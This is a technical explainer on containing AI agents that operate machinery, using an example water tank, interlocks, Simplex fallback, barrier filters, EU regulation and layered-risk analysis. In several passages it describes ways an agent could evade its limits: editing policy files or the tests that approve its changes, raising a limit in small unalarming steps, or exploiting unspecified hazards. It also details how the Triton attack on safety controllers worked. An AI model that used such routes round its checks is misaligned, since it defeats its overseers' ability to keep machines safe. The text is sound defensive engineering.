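The automatic check on new policies is weaker than the comparison between versions. It verifies that a policy has the right format, meets the four permit conditions, and accepts one legitimate example. A first draft that omitted the sensor conditions could pass, and under monotonic evolution the omission would remain until someone tightened the policy. In the tests, the reference policies would have exposed such an omission, but an owner writing a policy for a new device has no reference. Someone should therefore read the first version before installing it.

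A stricter policy isn't always safer. Requiring more evidence before unlocking a door or silencing a siren reduces the risk of misuse, but if an update makes it harder to close a tank's inlet valve, the tank may overflow. For actions that make the machine safe, the rule should be reversed so that the agent can't add conditions without approval.

Zhan and colleagues place the checking program outside the area that the skill-rewriting program can write to. They acknowledge that the host's operating system must enforce this separation. Their experiments assume that the attacker can't alter the stored state or bypass the check on new policies, so they don't test whether the separation holds. An agent with a path to the policy file, such as through the deployment server in the tank example, could defeat the scheme without submitting an update.

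### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 will make some of this separation a legal requirement. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive. An amendment in July 2026 left this date unchanged, and *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational risk organisation EUROGIP, confirmed it in August. Machines that manufacturers place on the market under the directive before the regulation applies may still be sold afterwards.

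The regulation's essential health and safety requirements oblige manufacturers to identify the software and data that are critical to a machine's safety and to protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must be able to show which safety software it has installed. It must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software or configuration, whether legitimate or not. Connecting another device to the machine, including a remote one, must not create a hazard.

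Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties. An agent installed by the owner may not count as a third party, but another provision covers changes it might make. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning. Under this provision, an agent could learn to fill the tank more efficiently but could not raise the 9 m³ limit.

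For machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and some degree of autonomy, the regulation adds three requirements:

- The control system must not cause the machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- The machine must be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, and these data must remain available for a year.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

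A separate record of interventions and new versions of the safety software must cover the five years after each upload. The record can show an inspector how a limit changed from 9 to 12, but it doesn't prevent the change. It is also useless if the agent can edit it, so it needs the same protection as the rules.

The regulation prescribes results, and manufacturers choose how to achieve them. A manufacturer could protect a limit with signatures, a separate computer or a hardware switch, but would have to show that its choice was adequate. The write-access rule would be a reasonable way to check the design, since letting the agent change a safety limit is hard to reconcile with the ban on hazardous changes.

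According to the European Parliament's summary, an outside body must assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. If a fixed 9 m³ rule protects the tank, an agent that only chooses targets would probably not count as such a component. If the owner replaced that rule with a learned model that decides when to close the valve, the model might count as one.

These duties fall mainly on manufacturers, but anyone who substantially modifies a machine can become its manufacturer under certain conditions, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *Neue Maschinenverordnung*, a notice for a German training course. A factory that connects an agent to an old robot should therefore find out whether the change counts as substantial.

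The July 2026 amendment came from the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI. Under it, the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk AI will no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that this leaves machinery without equivalent AI-specific rules until then, including rules on data governance and quality management.

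The objection is fair on those subjects. But under the Omnibus, the AI Act's requirements for AI in other regulated products also start only on 2 August 2028, so the equivalent rules for machinery won't necessarily come later. The Machinery Regulation's rules on corrupted software and self-evolving behaviour don't depend on the Commission's additions and will apply from January 2027. The larger uncertainty is what the Commission will write, and EUROGIP also says the practical effect will depend on this.

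### Learning and repair when the rules are locked

The write-access rule locks only the parts of the software that constrain the agent, so the agent can still learn from experience and recover from faults. The tank agent can record that demand rises on Mondays, improve its filling schedule and rewrite the procedure in its skill file. It needs someone else's approval only when it has learned something that calls for a different limit, for example that the tank can safely hold 9.5 m³.

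The owner can handle such changes as staged updates:

1. The agent writes its proposal to a staging area, a separate copy that controls no equipment.
2. A program that the agent can't edit lists every difference from the current version and runs a fixed set of tests, such as replaying last month's orders in a simulation.
3. An engineer reads the differences and the test results, and signs the new version if it is acceptable.
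4. The owner installs it on one machine and keeps the old version ready.
5. If it works for a set period, the owner installs it on the others.

If a change runs on one of the 20 tanks for a week before it reaches the rest, a fault that appears within a few days affects only that tank. The trial won't reveal a fault that appears only in winter, or a script written to behave differently after a certain date. The engineer has to look for such conditions in the code, which is easier when there is less code to review.

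The tests belong to the set C, because an agent that can edit them can approve its own work. The list of differences should compare each proposal with both the current version and the last version that someone fully examined. Otherwise an agent could raise the limit from 9 m³ to the top of the tank in five steps of 0.2 m³, none of which looks alarming.

Reading the differences doesn't work for a neural network, because a person can't tell from millions of changed numbers what the network will now do. When the network provides the protection, for instance by detecting people near a robot arm, the owner therefore has to rely on tests. If a new version makes no mistakes in 3,000 independent and representative trials, its error rate is below about one in 1,000, with 95 percent confidence. A network that learned continuously would change before anyone could finish such a test, so a copy should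 do the learning while the machine runs the last version that passed.

Urgent repairs are the hardest case. If the agent discovers at night that the gateway's limit is too high, it can't correct the rule, but it can lower its own target, alert the engineer and stop filling the tank, because these actions need only command authority. The owner can also have an engineer sign a simpler fallback version in advance and let the agent request it, provided that the fallback is at least as strict as the current one. A fault that keeps the tank from filling at all would have to wait for a person, so a plant that can't tolerate the delay needs an engineer on call.

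## Independent interlocks: limits that hold whatever the agent commands

A repair to the gateway can wait for an engineer only if something else keeps the tank safe in the meantime. An interlock is a mechanism that blocks or stops an action when a physical condition is unsafe, whatever anyone has commanded. An interlock that shuts off the tank's water at 9.5 m³ works even when the agent has ordered 12 m³, the gateway has let the order through and someone has deleted the controller's 9 m³ rule. To do so, it must not depend on the agent, the gateway or the controller, so it needs its own sensor, its own logic and preferably its own valve.

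### Mechanical limits and hard-wired switches

The simplest limits contain no electronics. An overflow pipe at the 9.8 m³ level carries surplus water to a drain, and if it can carry at least 1 m³ a minute, the tank can't spill. A narrower inlet pipe instead gives people more time to intervene. If it admits only 0.1 m³ a minute, filling the tank from 6 m³ takes 40 minutes instead of four. No agent can change the width of a pipe, but the narrow pipe makes legitimate filling take ten times as long.

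A float switch needs electricity but no software. Its float rises with the water and, at 9.5 m³, opens a contact in the wire that powers the inlet valve. As with the stop button, the valve then loses power and a spring closes it. A broken wire or a power cut has the same effect. If the spring takes ten seconds to close a fully open valve at a steady rate, about 0.08 m³ more water enters, and the volume stays below 9.6 m³.

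Float switches can also fail if the float sticks, or if a technician bridges the contacts during maintenance and forgets to remove the bridge. Neither fault shows during normal operation because the water never reaches 9.5 m³, so someone has to lift the float regularly and check that the valve closes.

### Therac-25: software in place of interlocks

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), shows the danger of leaving out such switches. The standard account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* by Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner (1993). The machine could treat patients with a weak electron beam or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a beam about a hundred times stronger at a metal target, which a turntable moved into place. If the strong beam ran without the target, it hit the patient directly.

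An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software, some of it adapted from older machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, and at least three died as a result.

In Tyler, Texas, an operator corrected the treatment mode within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The software did not register the correction, and the beam no longer matched the turntable. In Yakima, Washington, a counter returned to zero on every 256th pass through a routine, and at zero the program skipped its check of the turntable's position.

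The Therac-20's software also contained the Tyler fault, but its hardware interlocks stopped the beam, sometimes blowing a fuse, and the fault injured nobody. This is close to a controlled comparison of the same error with and without an independent interlock. However, the interlocks also hid the error. Users replaced fuses without learning that the software was at fault, and AECL reused the code in a machine that lacked the interlocks.

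AECL's 1983 safety analysis put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion, and apparently left out software errors. After the accidents, the company added hardware protection that didn't depend on the software. An owner who removes the tank's float switch because the agent program already checks the level would be repeating AECL's original decision to rely on software for protection.

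### The safety instrumented system

A float switch can cut one supply, but a chemical plant may have to stop the fuel, vent a gas and keep a cooling pump running, in the right order. Engineers give this task to a safety instrumented system (SIS), a separate set of sensors, logic and actuators that brings the plant to a safe state. Each of its functions links a condition to an action, such as "if the level exceeds 9.5 m³, close the emergency valve". The function must finish before the accident happens. At full flow the tank fills from 9.5 m³ to the top in 30 seconds, so an emergency valve that takes a minute to close is too slow.

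The international standards grade each function by how often it may fail when needed. At safety integrity level 2, for example, it may fail on fewer than one in 100 occasions, and at level 3 on fewer than one in 1,000. Engineers calculate these figures from the failure rates of the parts and the time between tests. The figures cover faults such as worn contacts and stuck valves, but not deliberate changes to the logic.

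This is possible because many safety systems run their logic on a programmable controller. Staff can then adjust a limit without rewiring anything, but so can anyone else with authority to reprogram the controller.

### Triton, 2017: how attackers reprogrammed the safety controllers

In 2017, attackers installed malware called Triton, or HatMan, on safety controllers at a petrochemical refinery in Saudi Arabia. The controllers were Schneider Electric's Triconex Tricon models, which can shut down equipment without waiting for a person. An investigator quoted by E&E News thought the worst case was a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide or an explosion. A 2019 E&E News investigation and Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) identify the plant as Petro Rabigh, but *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022), a MITRE report, states that no third party has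 confidently identified the victim.

The attackers got into the company's office network through a poorly configured firewall by May 2017 at the latest. A DMZ separated the office from the plant, but according to Idaho National Laboratory, it too was poorly configured. The attackers eventually reached the computer engineers used to program the safety controllers. The protocol between that computer and the controllers required no authentication, as CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019) explains. Owners could limit access by network address, but this would not have stopped an attacker using the permitted computer.

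The remaining barrier was a physical key on each controller. The malware could install itself only when the key was set to "program", according to ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018), a US government advisory. At least six of the refinery's controllers had their keys in that position. Alarms on the operators' screens showed this, but the plant's procedure only required staff to acknowledge them once a day, so staff dismissed them. Turning the keys to "run" before the attack would have prevented it.

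Turning the keys afterwards would not have helped, because CISA found that a compromised controller accepted the attackers' commands in every key position, including "run". The controller's software evidently read the key's position as an input, which altered software could ignore. A key wired to a memory chip's write-protection pin would not have this weakness. The malware changed only the copy of the firmware in working memory, though, so a full reset removed it.

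### Why the refinery shut down safely

The malware triggered two shutdowns. On 2 June 2017, one safety controller detected a fault and stopped the refinery. Schneider Electric's specialists examined the unit in their laboratory and found nothing very unusual, and the plant restarted after a week. On the evening of 4 August, six controllers began a safety shutdown that kept the refinery down for ten days. Idaho National Laboratory estimates the lost revenue from this second shutdown at about $938,000.

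A Tricon runs its program on three processors and compares them to detect a fault in any one. Responders found that the program code on the redundant processors had failed a validation check in August. The manufacturer had designed the controllers to bring the plant to a safe state after such a failure, and they did.

Jeffries and colleagues credit the controllers' internal mechanisms for this outcome. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the anomaly to bugs in the malware. These accounts are compatible, because the controllers caught a mistake that the attackers could have avoided. CISA fixed the known bugs in a copy of the malware, and tests confirmed that the fixed copy could run arbitrary code on a controller. The safe shutdown is therefore good evidence that the design copes with faults, but not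 that it would stop a more careful attacker.

Disabling a safety system harms nobody until something else goes wrong. CISA thinks the attackers very likely had a second component to disrupt the refinery's ordinary control system at the same time, but nobody has found one. In the US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, prosecutors allege that an employee of a Russian defence research institute worked with others to design Triton to let the refinery run unsafely while it appeared normal. No court has tested this allegation. Sources told E&E News that the attackers had meant to keep their access and wait, but triggered the August shutdown by accident.

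### What changed after Triton

Schneider Electric fixed the vulnerability in a June 2018 version and urged owners to move to a newer model, the Tricon CX. In 2022 the FBI warned that older controllers were still in use and open to a similar attack. It also disclosed that the attackers had broken into a file server after August 2017 to find out how the refinery had responded. According to the Department of Justice, they tried and failed in 2018 to break into the systems of a US company that ran similar refineries.

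Later Triconex controllers protect their programming with signatures. CISA calls this a stop-gap at best, because the certificates sit on the programming computer, which the attackers controlled. Signing would have been a stronger barrier if the private key had been kept elsewhere, as with Stuxnet.

The FBI also advises owners to audit the positions of the keys, lock the controllers in cabinets, display an alarm whenever a key is set to "program", and keep safety systems on an isolated network. The refinery had such an alarm, so the procedure for responding to it matters as much as the alarm itself. Other programs that need the safety system's data should receive it through a one-way gateway. An AI agent can get its readings this way too, and it is hard to think of a task that would justify letting it send data back to the safety system.

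Jeffries and colleagues also recommend protection that an attacker can't reach over a network, such as pressure relief valves and dikes around hazardous material. Safety logic can run on relays, where changing a rule means moving wires. This makes legitimate changes slower too, but a limit such as 9.5 m³ for a tank of fixed size may never need to change.

### Simplex: handing over to a simpler controller

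A trip at 9.5 m³ ends the filling, and someone may have to restart it. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), instead keeps the machine running by giving control to another program. Normally a complex controller that nobody can fully verify runs the machine, with a simple controller that engineers have verified as backup. A monitor watches the machine's state and switches to the simple controller before recovery becomes impossible.

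Sha's aviation example is the Boeing 777, which has a more advanced flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. For the tank, the complex controller could be the agent, which chooses valve openings from demand forecasts and electricity prices. The simple controller could be a short program that closes the valve when the level is high and opens it when the level is low. This program would waste money, but engineers can check every case.

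Deciding when to switch is the hard part. Suppose the monitor reads the level every ten seconds and the valve takes 30 seconds to close at a steady rate. At full flow, up to 0.17 m³ can enter before the next reading and another 0.25 m³ while the valve closes. The monitor therefore has to take over once the level exceeds about 9.58 m³. If the valve takes three minutes to close, 1.5 m³ enters during closing, and the threshold falls to about 8.33 m³.

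The simple controller's recovery region is the set of states from which it can still keep the machine safe. The monitor may leave the agent in charge only if the machine will still be in this region at the next reading, whatever the agent does until then. For machines with several interacting quantities, such as an aircraft's pitch, speed and height, Sha's method uses a Lyapunov function V, which measures how far the machine is from its desired state and never rises under the simple controller. If every state with V ≤ c is safe, the simple controller can take over in any of them and keep the machine within that set.

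The guarantee holds regardless of the agent's intelligence or aims, which makes Simplex attractive for language models. It depends on the monitor reading the true state, the machine behaving as the engineers calculated, and the agent being unable to modify the monitor or the simple controller. The owner also needs a rule for handing control back to the agent. If the monitor returned control as soon as the level fell to 9.57 m³, the agent could repeatedly push the tank close to its limit. The owner might let the agent resume only once the level is below 8 m³ and an operator has reviewed what happened.

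### A barrier filter for the tank

A control barrier filter lets the agent keep operating the system but limits its commands more tightly as the system nears an unsafe state. It replaces an excessive command with the nearest acceptable one, whereas a gateway that can only allow or refuse commands would have to reject it.

Let x be the level in cubic metres and u the net inflow in cubic metres a minute, so that dx/dt = u. The safety margin is h = 10 − x, and the tank doesn't overflow as long as h ≥ 0. Since the margin shrinks as fast as the water rises, dh/dt = −u. The filter allows the margin to shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left:

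dh/dt ≥ −αh, which is the same as u ≤ α(10 − x).

The constant α sets how quickly the water may approach the top. If the filter always enforces this condition, the margin after t minutes is at least h(0)e^(−αt), where h(0) is the margin at the start. That number gets ever smaller but never reaches zero, so the tank never overflows. When the agent requests an inflow r, the filter passes on the smaller of r and α(10 − x). With α = 0.2 per minute and a request for 1 m³ a minute, the results are:

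| Level (m³) | Margin (m³) | Inflow after filtering (m³ a minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Filling from 5 to 9 m³ takes four minutes at full flow and about eight with the filter. A larger α would shorten the filling time. With α = 1 per minute, the agent could use full flow all the way to 9 m³, but the valve would have to respond more quickly.

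The proof assumes that the filter adjusts the flow continuously. If it takes a reading every T minutes and holds the flow constant in between, the margin at the next reading is at least h(1 − αT). This lower bound is zero or more only if αT ≤ 1, so with α = 0.2, readings must be no more than five minutes apart. If they were six minutes apart, the filter could admit 6 m³ into a tank that already holds 5 m³.

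The filter also has to account for water from other sources. If rain adds w cubic metres a minute, the limit for the valve becomes α(10 − x) − w. When this is negative, closing the inlet isn't enough and something has to open the outlet. A filter can only choose among the actions available to the machine, so it can't help if none of them is safe.

Sensor faults do more damage than rain. If the sensor reads 5 m³ when the tank holds 9 m³, the filter calculates a limit of 1 m³ a minute instead of 0.2, and at full flow the tank fills in one minute. The controller's 9 m³ rule also fails if it uses the same sensor. Engineers can subtract a known measurement error from the margin, but allowing for an error of 4 m³ would leave the top 4 m³ of the tank unused whenever the sensor is right. A separate float switch at 9.5 m³ covers this failure. The water reaches the switch after 30 seconds, and the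 spring closes the valve ten seconds later.

The limits in the filter need protection from the agent too. In Du and Chan's general model, a language model may supply constraints and controller gains as well as targets. If the agent could also supply the 10 or the 0.2 in this filter, it could loosen the filter during its normal work, without changing a program. Du and Chan's design passes all of the language model's outputs through a safety filter, but this helps only if the filter's settings come from somewhere other than the language model.

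### Barrier filters on robots

For a robot arm, the margin can be the distance to a person minus a minimum distance. Suppose the minimum is 0.2 metres and α is 2 per second. The arm may then approach at up to 0.6 metres per second when it is 0.5 metres away, but only 0.1 metres per second when it is 0.25 metres away. If the person walks towards the arm at 1 metre per second from 0.5 metres away, the limit is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so the arm has to retreat at 0.4 metres per second or faster. Unlike RoboGuard, which checks a robot's plan, this kind of filter checks every movement.

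Since 2025, researchers have added such filters to vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into motor commands. *VLSA* (2025) presents a safety layer that an owner can add to a finished model. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes barrier functions as fast to compute and minimally invasive, and cites two earlier systems that require no changes to the underlying model. One enforces collision limits on the model's commands while the robot runs. The other enforces rules that depend on what objects are, which might, for example, keep a full cup away from a laptop.

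If safety limits cover only the gripper, the elbow can still hit someone. Two papers published in September 2026 address the rest of the arm. *VLPSA* (2026) aims at full-body safety, and *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) aims to protect against collisions between several parts of the arm and moving obstacles.

Some hazards are hard to express as a distance. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a robot without a filter lifted a bag and spilled its contents every time. The researchers used learned filters that estimate the safety margin from a neural network's internal representation of the camera images. One of them worked like Simplex, leaving the robot alone until it neared the limit and then overriding it. Of the filters compared, this one allowed the least lifting, but it also let the robot move the bag very little along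 the table. Abrupt overrides often have this drawback, and the researchers propose a smoother barrier filter to reduce it.

Speed was another obstacle. A filter that used a large network to predict the result of each possible movement could not evaluate 50 movements at once on a graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory. A version that skipped the prediction could evaluate thousands in ten milliseconds. Only the faster version is practical for an arm with many joints, because the arm has so many possible movements.

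A learned margin weakens the guarantee. The proof for the tank shows that h, the real distance to the top, stays positive. When a network estimates h from images, the same proof shows at most that the estimate stays positive. If the network overlooks a transparent bottle, the filter will not stop the arm from hitting it, even though the proof still holds for the estimate. The danger is greater if the filter depends on the robot model's own perception, since both can then miss the same object.

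Filters also change the situations a robot encounters. A model trained on uninterrupted demonstrations may fail to recover after a filter pushes the robot's arm aside, and may keep repeating the blocked movement. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) proposes training on more diverse demonstrations for robots that will run with a safety filter.

### DeepMind's cooling system: two checks on a learned controller

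Google's data centres used a learned controller with independent limits well before language models ran machines. In 2016 its AI laboratory, DeepMind, built a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment, and operators decided whether to apply them. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* announced in August 2018 that a new version was applying the settings itself.

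Every five minutes the system collected readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the system chose the one with the lowest predicted use among those that met a set of safety constraints. It checked the chosen actions against limits the operators had written. The data centre's local control system then checked the actions against its own limits before carrying them out.

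The second check had most of the value of an interlock because it ran on the equipment's own controls and didn't rely on the neural networks or the cloud servers. But it was still software, and presumably used many of the same sensors. The system also discarded actions when its predictions about them were too uncertain. Operators could take over at any time, and if the connection failed or the system broke a constraint, control passed to the conventional rules. That fallback resembles Simplex. A data centre needs a fallback because servers overheat if the cooling stops.

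DeepMind reported average energy savings of about 30 percent after some months of use. The operators had limited the system to a narrow range of conditions, giving up some possible savings for safety. DeepMind did not publish how often either check rejected an action, which would be the most useful figure for judging the checks.

Public accounts don't establish how many of Google's data centres still run the 2018 system, or what has replaced it. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Luo, Paduraru and colleagues from DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane, describes live trials of a related system at two other sites, with savings of about 9 and 13 percent. These trials show that the approach could work outside Google.

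### Hazards nobody specified

An interlock covers only the conditions its designers thought of. The tank's float switch doesn't respond if the agent lets the water freeze, and the barrier filter lets it open and close the valve every few seconds. Each opening satisfies u ≤ α(10 − x), but the pressure surges can eventually burst a pipe. An agent with an aim of its own could look for such a gap, and a well-meaning agent that optimises hard for low electricity costs might find one by accident.

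Adding limits helps until they conflict. Suppose a factory needs at least 2 m³ of water in the tank to cool a furnace, so the owner adds an interlock that opens the inlet at 2 m³. Another interlock closes the inlet if a sensor detects contaminated water in the supply. Someone has to decide in advance which has priority when both are triggered, and with 20 interlocks there are 190 pairs to consider. Setting limits is harder for home robots, because nobody can list everything in a kitchen that an arm shouldn't touch, tip or heat.

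### Machines that cannot simply stop

Closing the inlet valve makes the tank safe for as long as necessary. Shutting something off doesn't do the same for an aircraft in flight, a car in the fast lane or a heating system in winter. Such machines must keep operating to be safe, for example to land or pull over, so the protection needs a working controller, sensors and power. A Simplex arrangement suits them better than a switch, but its simple controller has to do more than a switch does, which gives engineers more to verify.

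Stopping a machine can be dangerous. A robot arm that loses power while holding a heavy part may drop it, so many arms have brakes that a spring applies when the power fails. The designer has to decide what each actuator should do when it loses power. The inlet valve should close, but the valve that supplies cooling water to a furnace should probably stay open.

### Needless interventions

The refinery's ten-day outage shows that a shutdown can be expensive even when nothing breaks. Shutdowns and restarts also put equipment through unusual conditions, so avoiding needless ones improves safety too. A common remedy is to install three sensors and shut the plant down when at least two give a dangerous reading. A single faulty sensor then can't cause a needless shutdown or prevent a justified one.

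An automatic override that relies on a single sensor can itself be a hazard. The Boeing 737 MAX had a flight-control function, intended to make the aircraft handle more safely, that relied on one sensor measuring the angle of the airflow. On two flights, one in 2018 and one in 2019, false readings caused the function to push the nose down repeatedly. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

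Attackers can also trip interlocks deliberately. If the agent can fill the tank to 9.5 m³, someone who steers it can halt the factory at any time by tripping the float switch. The controller's 9 m³ rule reduces this problem by stopping ordinary orders well short of the interlock, so a trip then means that something above the interlock has failed.

Staff should therefore investigate every trip, including whether anyone has tampered with the software. The Therac-20's blown fuses and the refinery's shutdown in June 2017 were both warnings, and in each case people restored the machine without finding the cause. Frequent false alarms make this hard to keep up, and if an interlock stops work every week for no good reason, someone will eventually bypass it.

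## How the protections combine and what they share

If someone bypasses the float switch, a bad command causes an overflow only if the gateway and the barrier filter both fail too. How much these layers protect the tank depends on how often each one fails and whether a single event can make several fail together.

### Multiplying the layers

Chemical engineers combine such figures using layers of protection analysis (LOPA). They take one cause and one consequence, such as a bad command from the agent and an overflowing tank, then estimate how often the cause occurs and multiply that frequency by each layer's probability of failing when it is needed.

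Suppose the controller has no 9 m³ rule, so three layers separate a bad command from an overflow. The gateway misses 1 bad command in 100, the barrier filter misses 1 in 100, and the float switch fails 1 time in 1,000. These figures are invented, like all the tank's failure rates below. If the layers fail independently, the probability that a bad command causes an overflow is

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 10 million.

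With one bad command a month, the tank would overflow about once in 800,000 years. No plant can check this estimate against experience, so its accuracy depends on the figures used to calculate it. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, complain that analysts often copy these figures from a list without testing whether their own equipment achieves them. Bridges and Dowell, both consultants, helped originate the method.

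Each layer's probability of failure also has to include everything that can disable the layer. Several companies found that their pressure relief valves failed 0.1 to 2 percent of the time. But about 1 to 4 percent of the time, staff had left a shut-off valve next to the relief valve closed, which makes the relief valve useless, even with a tag on the shut-off valve as a reminder. Similarly, if technicians leave the float switch's contacts bridged 1 time in 100, its probability of failure rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 91.

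Bridges and colleagues apply a similar rule to people and count each working group only once per scenario. If the evening shift approves the agent's targets, the owner can't also count that shift as the layer that responds to the high-water alarm.

The number of layers a tank needs depends on how much damage an overflow would do, which is also easy to misjudge. When a petrol tank overfilled at Buncefield in England in 2005, a series of explosions started a fire that engulfed 20 large tanks and cost about £1 billion. According to Bridges and colleagues, most analysts would have predicted only a pool of burning petrol beside the tank.

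### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure occurs when several components fail for the same reason. For example, a faulty level sensor gives wrong readings to both the gateway's state check and the barrier filter if they share it. Bridges and colleagues say analysts cannot use LOPA on layers that aren't independent, and need a method such as a fault tree, which traces how combinations of failures lead to an accident.

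In the functional safety standard IEC 61508, the beta factor (β) is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with others. Suppose the owner fits two level sensors, each of which fails 1 time in 100. If they fail independently, both fail 1 time in 10,000. With β = 15 percent, the probability that both fail is about 0.15 × 0.01 + (0.85 × 0.01)², or 1 in 640.

The 15 percent comes from field data. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They suggest 15 percent for level, pressure, temperature and flow sensors, where the industry's handbook had 6 percent. For other safety equipment they suggest 11 to 20 percent, where the handbook had 5 to 7 percent. The results varied widely between installations, and some installations had no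 common-cause failures in certain equipment groups.

The Research Council of Norway and an industry forum, whose members include oil companies and suppliers of safety systems, funded the work. The findings make the members' equipment look less reliable, so the sponsors' interests probably don't explain the findings.

*Towards an Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems* (Govardhan Rao, 2026) finds that the IEC 61508 checklist for estimating β often errs in the opposite direction, giving values that are too cautious. Both findings can be true because they concern different industries and different sources of β. The railway data also show that operational factors cause most common-cause failures, although the standard concentrates on design.

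For an AI agent's limits, the larger problem is that β leaves out some common causes of failure. The method in an annex to the standard (IEC, 2010) covers hardware-related failures, but not an intruder who rewrites two programs from one computer.

### One workstation behind several layers

Suppose engineers maintain the gateway and the barrier filter from one workstation, which can rewrite both. When a bad command arrives, an intruder controls this workstation with a probability of 1 in 200. In that case only the float switch remains, so this route adds

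1/200 × 1/1,000 = 5 in a million.

The original 1 in 10 million hardly matters beside this. The total is about 5.1 in a million, some 50 times the first estimate.

Improving the gateway so that it missed only 1 bad command in 1,000 would reduce the total by less than 2 percent. But if engineers maintained the gateway and the filter from separate workstations, each with its own 1 in 200 chance of compromise, the total would fall to about 2 in 10 million. This assumes that the workstations don't share an administrator's password. If they do, anyone who steals it can get into both, and the second workstation adds almost no protection.

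If the single workstation can also disable the switch, the probability of an overflow rises to about 1 in 200. The workstation cannot disable a hard-wired float switch, but it can disable a programmable safety controller if the owner installs one in place of the switch and connects it to the same workstation. The Triton attackers reached the refinery's safety controllers through the computer used to program them.

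Layers can also share a mistake. If an engineer wrongly believes that the tank holds 12 m³, the gateway may permit a target of 11 m³, the filter may calculate its margin from 12 m³, and the float may hang above the rim. The tank would then overflow even though all three layers worked as designed.

### Why the product misleads against an attacker

Multiplying the probabilities of failures assumes that they happen independently, but an attacker can cause them together. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026) describes a possible attack on a reservoir. The attacker feeds the controller a false low water level, so it keeps the gates closed, and also suppresses the alarms, so the operator has no reason to step in while the water rises. An ordinary safety study covers both faults, but as separate accidents. If each occurred independently on 1 day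 in 1,000, they would coincide about once in a million days, but an attacker can cause both on any day.

An attacker also chooses the route. *How hard can it be?* (2024) models an attack as a tree of steps and rates the system by the route most likely to succeed:

max over A of ∏ α(a),

where A is a set of steps that completes the attack and α(a) is the probability that step a succeeds. If the workstation can disable all three layers, an attacker who relies on chance failures in each one succeeds 1 time in 10 million. Taking over the workstation succeeds 1 time in 200, so the tank's rating is 1 in 200, however good the gateway is. The measure assumes that the attacker knows the system perfectly, which makes it cautious, but it can't include a route that nobody has put in the tree.

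The individual probabilities are unreliable too, because a gateway that misses 1 bad command in 100 may miss the same one every time. An owner also cannot easily estimate how likely an attack is. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, criticised this kind of multiplication in planning against terrorism. *Towards a Reconceptualisation of Cyber Risk* (2018) extends his criticism to computer attacks. It argues that the defender's estimate is largely meaningless because attackers respond to what they think the defender expects. If the owner guards the workstation closely because it looks like the most likely target, an attacker may try a supplier's modem instead.

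De Salis concludes in *Cyber and IEC61511* that engineers can only assess safety functions against cyber attack qualitatively, because no precise numbers are available. Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) remains useful for worn contacts and stuck valves. It may also work for an agent's occasional slips, provided the agent doesn't repeat the same slip every day.

### Counting components and testing layers alone

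A more dependable measure of protection against an attacker is the smallest number of separate components the attacker must compromise to defeat every layer. To find it, an engineer takes each component in turn and marks everything that someone controlling it could rewrite or disable, including through other programs, as in the write-access rule. If no single component gives control over all the layers, the engineer tries pairs, then groups of three.

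| Arrangement | Chance that a bad command causes an overflow (invented figures) | Components to compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Three layers, no compromise considered | 1 in 10 million | 3 |
| Separate workstations for gateway and filter | 2 in 10 million | 3 |
| One workstation for gateway and filter | 5 in a million | 2 |
| One workstation for all three layers | 1 in 200 | 1 |

The count does not depend on an estimate of how likely an attack is, but it gives a well-protected server the same weight as a device with a default password. The engineer should therefore record what each compromise requires, such as a password, a signing key or a visit to the plant. Devices that share a password count as one. Two components may protect the tank better than three if one of the two is a float switch that nobody can reach over a network. Protecting the network alone is not enough, so De Salis also asks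 for barriers that are independent of cyber attack.

Each layer also needs a test with the others switched off. If a tester sends 1,000 bad commands through the whole system, the gateway stops about 990 and only about 10 reach the filter. The float switch will probably never act, so the tester would not find out if it was broken.

To test the filter alone, the owner can disconnect the valve, set the gateway to forward everything and supply a level reading of 9 m³. With the settings used earlier, the filter should reduce a request for full flow to 0.2 m³ a minute. Someone must then restore the gateway's rules and check them, because leaving them off would make the tank less safe than before the test.

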